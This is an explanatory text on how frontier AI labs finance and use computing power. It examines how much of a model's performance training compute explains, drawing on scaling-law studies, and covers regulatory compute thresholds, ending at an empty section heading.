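# How compute, money and staff turn into frontier AI performance

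## What a frontier AI lab buys and what it competes for

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, whose best model is among the most capable in the world. Its largest expense is computing power, or compute, and it competes with other frontier labs for a few thousand researchers. Outsiders only partly know how labs turn money, chips and people into a leading model, because the companies publish little about any of them. Many of the firmer numbers date from 2026, when SpaceX and Anthropic first sold shares to the public and had to publish their accounts.

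A large stock of chips does not guarantee a leading model. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which SpaceX later acquired, built one of the world's largest AI data centres, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its Grok models. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic, which develops the rival Claude models. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* put the capacity at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia processors. According to CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal*, Musk said SpaceX had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2. Anthropic was so short of chips that it had been limiting how much its customers could use Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told developers that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but that revenue and usage in the first quarter had grown at an annualised rate of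 eightyfold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

### The labs and where their money comes from

Five American labs have the most compute. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, are standalone companies that buy chips with money from customers and investors. OpenAI's products, including ChatGPT, have more than a billion weekly users in total. The company earns money from subscriptions, advertising and usage-based fees, according to *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), by its chief financial officer. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought it at least $100,000 in revenue over twelve months, according to Financial Express's report on its share prospectus, *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

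Neither company could have paid for its growth out of sales alone. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November 2026, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It raised another $26 billion in a private share sale led by its hardware and data-centre suppliers, and The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) put its cash afterwards at about $230 billion. Some of the firms that sell Anthropic compute also own part of it. Amazon holds nearly 15% of the shares and Google around 13%, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

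Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of companies whose revenue comes largely from advertising. Their parent companies give them money and chips but also need chips for other work. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. About half of Google's capacity goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, and runs Google's Gemini models for companies. Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world total and used much of it to choose the posts and advertisements people see on its platforms.

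SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, can draw on income from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite-internet business, and on the money SpaceX raised by going public. It also earns rent from Anthropic and others. SpaceX as a whole made capital investments of $19.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

### Chips, operations and megawatts

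The industry measures a lab's compute in chips, arithmetic operations or electrical power, and the three are easy to confuse. An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's are called GPUs, Google's TPUs, and Amazon's Trainium. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, can perform up to 1,979 trillion FLOPs per second when each number takes up 8 bits of memory.

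Most labs use a mix of chips, so a simple chip count is misleading. Epoch AI (2026) converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and networking equipment, based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). One megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100s, which at peak speed would perform about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 1.2 × 10²³ in a day. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts per chip but does the work of 2.53 H100s. A megawatt runs only about 480 of these, but they provide as much computing power as roughly 1,210 H100s, three quarters more than the H100s the same electricity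 could run. Colossus 1 has 300 megawatts of power and 220,000 chips of different ages, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s.

These measures are all upper limits. A figure in megawatts usually means nameplate capacity, the power that installed chips would draw at full use, whether or not they are running. The H100-equivalent is based on the manufacturer's specified speed and leaves out differences in memory and in the connections between chips.

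Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that each of the five labs in this unit used or rented, regardless of who owned it.

| Lab | Compute in December 2025, millions of H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
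| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The order at the top is uncertain because nobody outside Google knows how much of its compute DeepMind gets. OpenAI's figure is better supported, since the company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. The estimate for Anthropic starts from 1.4 gigawatts, which OpenAI gave its own investors in a memo about its competitor. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent less than half as much on cloud computing in 2025 ($6.8 billion, compared with OpenAI's $16.3 billion). Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for each unit of it. SpaceX's AI division probably had the least compute of the five at the start of 2026, and within months it was renting compute to the third largest.

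### Experiments, training and inference

A lab uses its chips for experiments, final training runs and inference. In experiments, researchers train small models to compare methods, produce artificial training data, test ideas at several sizes before trusting them, and train models that the company never releases. The final training run produces the model that is released to customers. When people speak of a model's size or cost, they usually mean its training compute, the total number of operations used to train it. Inference is running the finished model to answer users or do work for them.

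Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went into the final training of models it released. Their estimates for two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, are 12% and 23%. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of operations performed than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, between jobs or while someone looks for a bug.

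Inference competes with research for the same budget and often for the same chips. By Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025; a year earlier, research had the larger share. The two are also not fully distinct. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts a task many times and software rewards the good attempts, most of the computing consists of running the model, as in inference.

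A lab cannot always move chips between serving customers and research. When Amazon or Microsoft runs a lab's model for its own cloud customers, the lab may not control those chips and so cannot use them for research. OpenAI has also designed a chip, Jalapeño, specifically for inference and plans to begin installing it by the end of 2026.

### What it means to be ahead

Labs compete on at least three things: test scores, quality in paid use, and revenue. A lab can do well on one and badly on another. Test scores are the most public. Developers and outside evaluators give models fixed sets of problems and count the correct answers. Quality in paid use is harder to observe. It depends on whether the service is available and whether a customer gets a job done at an acceptable price and speed. Revenue also depends on sales staff, prices and the number of chips.

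A model that scores well on tests may not do as well at paid work. A test normally has a clear question and a checkable answer, while a customer's task may be vague and long, and a mistake may be expensive. The cost of serving a model can also change without any change in its scores. Friar reported that OpenAI used one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to improve the software that serves customers, and the cost of serving fell by 20%. Customers may get a cheaper or faster product as a result.

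A lab's capacity limits how much revenue it can earn from a good model. In the spring of 2026, customers wanted to use Claude more than Anthropic's limits allowed. On the day of the SpaceX deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for its programming tool, Claude Code, on paid plans. It could then sell more use of Claude, although the model itself had not improved that day.

SpaceX is an even clearer example of why an AI developer's revenue is a poor measure of its models' quality. Its AI segment took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times the previous quarter's revenue. Most of this came from renting out data centres, while Grok remained overshadowed by competitors' models, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to a passage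 of SpaceX's prospectus reproduced by Willison (2026). At that rate, Anthropic's rent would make up about half of the segment's revenue for the quarter.

The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Yet the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by only about four months in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Part of the reason Chinese companies earn so much less must be that anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without paying its developer.

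Revenue is an imperfect measure even for comparing the two largest sellers. Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's or quarter's sales, scaled up to a year) reached $81 billion at the end of October 2026. OpenAI's was $50 billion that month, according to a source quoted in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). But Anthropic counts everything that customers pay for Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and records the cloud companies' share as an expense. OpenAI used to count only its fifth of comparable sales through Microsoft, and since April 2026 it has received no share of them. Sales through the clouds made up 20 to 25% of Anthropic's revenue from running its models in 2025. If that proportion still held, Anthropic's total without them would be a little over $60 billion, so the difference in accounting explains part of its lead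 but probably not all of it.

### From money to a model

OpenAI describes its business as a loop in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). Compute makes better research possible, research yields better models, better models attract users, and users bring revenue that pays for more compute. Friar supports this with figures showing that OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then past $20 billion. Capacity and revenue rose together, but three years of figures from one fast-growing company are too few to separate cause from effect. More chips let OpenAI serve more customers, and revenue from customers helped it rent more chips. Anthropic's shortage in 2026 is better evidence that capacity can hold revenue back, and SpaceX's position in the same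 months is evidence that capacity alone does not produce a sought-after model.

The loop only briefly covers the steps between the data centre and the model, where labs with similar budgets can get different results. A lab first has to turn money into capacity through contracts, chips, buildings and power. That capacity yields useful computation only if the chips are busy with the right work. Researchers use the computation for experiments and apply what they learn to a training run. The lab then has to find customers who will pay for the model, and their money, together with any new investment, funds the next round.

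For the first steps there is a simple formula, a rearrangement of the one with which Denain and Wu turned training runs into dollars:

*operations = (money ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation*

Utilisation here is model FLOP utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical peak that goes into the model's own calculations during training. At $2 per chip-hour, a million dollars rents 500,000 chip-hours. With 16-bit numbers, which training often uses, an H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. The million dollars therefore yields about 2.7 × 10²³ operations at 15% utilisation, 4.5 × 10²³ at 25% and 6.2 × 10²³ at 35%. Denain and Wu treated that whole range as plausible for the main part of training at the Chinese companies, so utilisation alone could give one developer more than twice as much computation as another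 with the same budget and rental price.

The formula doesn't measure whether the operations were worth performing, which is where people matter most. They also matter earlier. Executives decide years ahead how much capacity to order, and Amodei's plan for tenfold growth is an example of how far off such a forecast can be. Engineers keep the chips running and write the software that determines utilisation. Researchers choose which experiments to run and interpret the results.

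AI systems now do much of the work around these decisions. Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, at a company with about 5,300 employees. In August, AI agents did 3.1 working days of work for every human working day in OpenAI's research organisation, and Friar wrote that people still set the research priorities and judged the results. A lab that uses most of its research compute to find out what works is mostly buying knowledge. Its staff remember some of that knowledge, and a competitor who learns it from them can skip many of the experiments.

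## How much of a model's performance training compute explains

Training compute predicts performance well when one model used a hundred times as much as another, but poorly when the difference is a factor of two or three, which is closer to the gap between today's leading labs.

The predictions come from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The usual measure of performance is loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published the version that most later work starts from:

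*loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28*

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. Because the exponents are small, each improvement takes much more compute than the last. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained a series of small models and found that ten times the compute cut the removable part of the loss by about 19%.

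As models improve, their test scores follow an S-shaped curve. Scores stay near the level of guessing while a test is too hard, then climb, and flatten out near 100%. To turn the curve into a straight line, statisticians use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 30% has about −0.85 and 85% about 1.73.

### Splitting performance into compute and methods

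Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. They collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most were open-weight models from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, to which they added proprietary models from other sources. Their measure of performance was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with scores adjusted for lucky guesses. They then fitted this equation:

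*log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder*

The period effect is how much developers in general had gained since the first of three periods. The developer effect is how much better or worse a company's models do than those of small developers, given their compute and release date. The remaining variation is specific to the individual model. With the other terms fixed, ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

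An effect in log-odds means little on its own, so Mertens and colleagues converted each one into a compute factor, M, the number of times more compute that would have had the same effect:

*M = 10^(effect ÷ 0.789)*

For example, the period effect for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5, so a developer in the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so shared methods improved by a factor of roughly 3.5 a year.

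The same conversion gives the developer factors below. Each range runs from one standard error below the estimate to one above, with the compute coefficient held at 0.789.

| Developer | Compute factor relative to small developers | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 50–76 |
| Microsoft | 60 | 47–78 |
| xAI | 13 | 1.5–118 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 1.4–79 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.2–60 |
| Google | 6 | 3.5–11 |
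| Meta | 5 | 2.1–11 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 1.2–4.4 |

Nvidia and Microsoft rank highest, although neither had the best model. Both released small models that did well for their size. Some of that efficiency may come from compute that the data leave out. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation, but the usual count covers only the small model's own training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, using 3% of BERT's training compute. Microsoft's Phi models also relied heavily on artificial training data.

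Models from the same company also differ a lot in how efficiently they use compute. After allowing for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in performance, developers 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to the model and could come from the choice of training data, a deliberate focus on one subject, or luck.

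### From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5

Yet the same paper attributes 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. This figure comes from applying the equation to the highest-scoring models of the first and last periods. Compute accounted for 77% of the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B and 88% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The difference between their scores breaks down as follows.

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
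|---|---|
| Compute, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 operations | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer, from Meta to OpenAI | +0.3 |
| The individual models | −1.3 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 |

The score rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for GPT-4.5. By this calculation, the extra compute alone would have raised it to about 89%. The last component is negative because GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model with that much compute, while Llama 2 70B did better than it predicts for a Meta model with its compute.

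Compute gets most of the credit because it grew about 5,000-fold between these two models, but both endpoints probably make the frontier seem to have moved faster than it did. Llama 2 70B was the best model of the first period in this dataset, but OpenAI had released the more capable GPT-4 a few months earlier, in March 2023. OpenAI never published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the figure of 10^27.6 operations (about 4 × 10²⁷) rests on outside estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Epoch AI counts Grok-3, released the same month as GPT-4.5, as the first model in its data to pass even 10²⁶ operations.

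The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in training compute of the largest models at about fivefold a year, which would be a 13-fold increase over the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. With the published coefficient, that increase would add about 0.9 in log-odds, not much more than the 0.7 from shared progress. Compute would still be the largest contributor, but it would no longer explain nearly all of the gain in performance.

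Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute came from LifeArchitect.ai. The best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, with a score of 73.2%, and compute was still the largest contributor, at +1.5. This support is weaker than it seems, because the four published components add up to 1.2, while the two scores imply a gain of about 1.8.

DeepSeek V3's compute also looks wrong. The dataset lists 10^25.8 operations, which equals 6 × N × D for its 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. But DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters, about 37 billion, for each token. Counting only those gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one-eighteenth as many. The higher figure makes DeepSeek seem less efficient than it was, and attributes to compute some of the performance that came from the model's design.

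### What the equation implies for close rivals

If two labs release models in the same period and one uses twice as much compute, the equation gives the model with more compute an advantage of 0.24 in log-odds. If the other model scores 80%, it should score about 83.5%. Efficiency can make a larger difference, even between models with the same developer, period and compute. Around a typical score of 80%, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would score about 68%, and one at the 90th about 88%. The spread between flagship models is probably narrower, since the data include many small and specialised models. But it would have to be far narrower for a twofold lead in compute to reliably decide which lab had the better model.

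The developer effects can't settle the matter either. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the standard errors are almost as large as the effects. A 95% interval for OpenAI's factor runs from about 0.2 to 550, so OpenAI could be less efficient than a small developer or hundreds of times more efficient. The estimates are this uncertain because too few of these companies' models had known compute. The three estimated effects are also close to one another.

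Mertens and colleagues also found a smaller coefficient on compute, 0.467 instead of 0.789, when they looked only at the 61 larger models from major developers. With the smaller coefficient, ten times the compute would raise a score from 50% to 61%, instead of 69%. Every compute factor is then larger, because it takes more compute to match a given improvement in method. Shared progress is equivalent to about 51 times as much compute in this group, against 7.5 times in the full sample. The group is small and the estimate is rough, but the importance of methods relative to compute clearly depends on which models are included.

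Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without access to growing amounts of compute, and their evidence supports this. A lab that falls behind by a factor of 100 in compute would have to make up 1.6 in log-odds through better methods, which is more than the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of model efficiency. The regression is of little help in predicting which of several labs with ample compute will lead.

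### Methods that need scale to pay off

The equation adds the contributions of compute and methods separately, but a new method may help a lab more if it trains larger models. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether it does by rebuilding older kinds of language model and training them alongside newer ones.

They started with an earlier Epoch AI estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and swapped its components one at a time for older ones. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The separate gains, including the one from switching to the Transformer itself, would multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for better data and other methods they did not test, they could account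 for less than a hundredfold gain at this scale.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017, grew with compute. In a comparison of the two, the Transformer's loss fell faster as training runs got larger. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating these trends to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, gave a gap of 352 times.

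A second change also helped mainly in large training runs. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised using most additional compute to train larger models, so that ten times the compute would mean about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. DeepMind showed in 2022, with the scaling law known as Chinchilla, that parameters and data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. The two approaches hardly differ in small training runs, but by 2023 the newer one gave a 3.7-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total gain since 2012 at 3,360-fold, with these two changes making up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

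The total is very uncertain because the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the results at 2023 levels are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two slopes were up to 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485 to about 36,000, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at small scale. The two large changes remained the main source of progress throughout that range.

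Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* shows how much efficiency gains depend on growth in compute. It uses an earlier version of the same study, which gave higher estimates. Efficiency rose about 21,400-fold along the actual path of compute from 2017 to 2025, but only 155-fold for someone limited to 10¹⁸ operations throughout. A laboratory with small training runs could therefore apply the same published research as OpenAI and gain far less from it.

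For the "secret sauce" regression, this means that some of the performance attributed to compute is due to methods that only work well with a lot of it. Mertens and colleagues checked whether compute had become more valuable in later periods. Their estimates suggested that it had, but were too uncertain to confirm it. Their data also covered a much shorter period, and nearly all their models were already Transformers.

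*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers looked for and found methods that favour scale because compute was growing, and that they might find other methods if it stopped growing. Academic groups with little compute already develop such alternatives to some extent. If the paper is right, the past is a weaker guide to how a lab with a fixed supply of chips would fare.

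Better data may matter even more than better model designs. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 experiment by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his collaborators, compared models trained with different combinations of public data and model recipes from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data increased efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes increased it 3.7-fold. Together they multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, well below most other estimates. Data may matter less at the frontier, because small models have little room for useless text and so benefit most from careful filtering. The public recipes also leave out any techniques that labs keep secret. Many of the changes to model design were meant to stop large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that hardly shows in a small run.

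### How fast methods are improving

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures performance more broadly than a single exam does, by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. A model's score on a test depends on how far its capability exceeds the test's difficulty, so models can share a scale even if they never took the same test. GPT-4's capability on this scale is 1.60, GPT-4.5's is 2.09 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

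Capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. Comparing models within a family should isolate the effect of compute, because they share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. After subtracting this effect, methods accounted for a gain of 0.297 units a year at the frontier. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

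The frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so better methods accounted for about half of that progress. That is a much larger share than in the step from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, and close to the share the same regression would give with a 13-fold rise in compute. But the estimate depends heavily on the three Llama families. One of them implies a fourfold improvement a year and another twentyfold, and the full uncertainty range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues also assumed that a method is worth the same at every scale, because they had too little data to test whether it is.

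On their scale, the ten best models in 2025 lay within about 0.2 units of each other, equivalent to four or five months of progress at the frontier. By the Llama slope, that gap corresponds to a 3.3-fold difference in compute. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, which had come out a month earlier, even though Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about a fifth as much training compute. Some of this mismatch between compute and score may reflect methods that can't be seen in public data, or errors in the compute estimates.

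Other estimates of the yearly improvement vary just as much. Those that Epoch AI reviewed ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, including their margins of error. The review's best guess, which includes training after the initial stage, was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. Estimates from experiments tend to be lower than those from comparing released models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), too, the estimate from retraining old designs is well below the others.

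One reason is that developers with the most compute also tend to have the best methods and data, so comparisons of released models can mistake one advantage for the other. Epoch AI's review describes an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that, because of this, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than an earlier estimate. The disagreement is also partly about what to measure. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM but, assuming mixture-of-experts gives a constant twofold gain over an ordinary Transformer, does not grow at all compared with that Transformer.

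### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Since late 2024, much of the progress has come from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers first train these models to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute used while answering. With those models included, training compute was still the main driver at the frontier but accounted for less of the progress.

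Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used data on open-weight models up to March 2026, including recent reasoning models. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated a ceiling that 98% of models do not exceed, rather than an average score. They then checked whether the ceiling for older models still held for newer ones. It held on four of six tests, including MMLU-Pro, with the share of newer models below it within two percentage points of the expected 98%. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, newer models kept exceeding the ceiling.

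According to Zhang and colleagues, the best score within reach of a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics test, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A model this small can learn to reason through a problem, but it has limited room for facts. Size and compute therefore matter unusually much on MMLU-Pro, the test on which the "secret sauce" study mainly relies. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with MATH Level 5, compute's share of the top score in the last period was 73% instead of 88%, and the spread between individual models was 186-fold instead of 41-fold.

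OpenAI may have made several generations of progress without a larger pretraining run. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) says that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. Kourabi and Patel work for SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, and OpenAI has not published the details. GPT-4o scores 1.77 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The Llama slope implies that achieving this gain through pretraining alone would have taken about 190 times as much compute. That figure is very rough, and GPT-5 also uses more compute to answer each question. Epoch AI's review puts the gain from early reasoning models at about tenfold on mathematics and science tests.

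Reinforcement learning also needs compute, but outsiders know little about how much. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, Nvidia used about 10²³ operations to teach reasoning to Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and Microsoft used fewer than 10²⁰ for Phi-4-reasoning. Nvidia started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the reasoning stage added less than 1% to that. Both companies also trained on data generated by other models, and these totals may not include the compute used to generate it. The reinforcement learning stage is probably much bigger at the largest labs. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses only 5–20% of a chip's peak speed, less than pretraining does, so counting operations would also understate its cost.

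It is still unclear whether larger labs get more out of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only reward a model for tasks it solves at least occasionally, which favours strong base models. Forethought thinks the gains probably grow with scale, but found no experiment that measures this. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also says the data on scaling reinforcement learning is limited, and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. A lab can sometimes get the same result by letting a model work longer on each question. This shifts compute from training to inference, which a measure of training compute does not include.

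### Training compute as a legal threshold

Governments use training compute to decide which models need special oversight. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has additional duties. The United States' AI Diffusion Framework set a threshold of 10²⁶ for some of its controls, but the Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025.

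A compute threshold is practical because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before the run begins, whereas a test of dangerous abilities needs a finished model. A threshold is also good at separating models of very different scale. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations will almost certainly be more capable than one from the same year trained with 10²³. But a threshold works badly for models close to it, because a well-made model just below it may be better than a poor one just above. Compute can't rank the leading labs for the same reason.

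The threshold also corresponds to greater capability as methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 takes about 4 × 10²³ in 2026. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, it takes 10²². Mertens and colleagues found a comparable fall in the compute needed for a modest score of 15% on MMLU-Pro. Between early 2023 and the end of their data, the smallest model from a major developer that could reach that score went from about 10^23.1 operations to 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. Distillation speeds this up, because a small model can gain abilities from a large one while staying far below the threshold.

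If many improvements only help in large training runs, a limit on compute would hold back capabilities for longer. Forethought applies this to proposals for an international cap on the size of training runs. One proposal would cap runs at 10²⁴ operations and also restrict research into better methods, because it assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If runs were capped, that compute might fall more slowly, which would weaken the case for restricting research. But Forethought's argument is based mainly on pretraining, and Nvidia's and Microsoft's reasoning models show that developers can add useful abilities with little additional training compute.

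This complicates rules about modified models. Epoch AI expects the EU to treat an adapted version of a large model as a new model only if the changes significantly alter its risk. A regulator can't judge that just from the compute used for the changes. Outsiders also have trouble checking which models pass the threshold. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. That may be the best available method, but the estimate then provides no independent information about what the model can do.

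The largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Raising the threshold would keep the number manageable and concentrate oversight on the frontier, but it would also exempt models as capable as those that worried lawmakers when they chose 10²⁵. As of April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the figure, and it had not committed to doing so (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

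## How money becomes computing capacity

A lab can buy chips and run them in its own data centres, or rent capacity from a company that has done so. Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of the chips their labs use, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Either way, more than a year can pass between signing a contract and running the chips. The capacity a lab has today therefore depends on what its executives expected, and could pay for, a year or more earlier.

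### Equity, debt and revenue

Unlike Google and Meta, Anthropic can't draw on advertising profits. It needed investors because its revenue in 2023 was only $41 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Amazon and Google agreed that year to invest a combined $6 billion, and Anthropic spent much of it on their cloud services, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Amazon invested $8.0 billion between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, loans that an investor can later swap for shares. It has also offered Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

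Larger sums now come from lenders outside the computing industry. In October 2026 Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone arranged $63 billion for a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom pays the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Lenders want this protection partly because the chips are Google's TPUs, which fewer companies can use than Nvidia's, so another company to lease them would be harder to find.

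Anthropic can also pay up to $42 billion of its rent to Broadcom in convertible notes. The notes carry 9% interest, which rises to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, so its borrowing would become more expensive when sales were weak.

### Owning and renting

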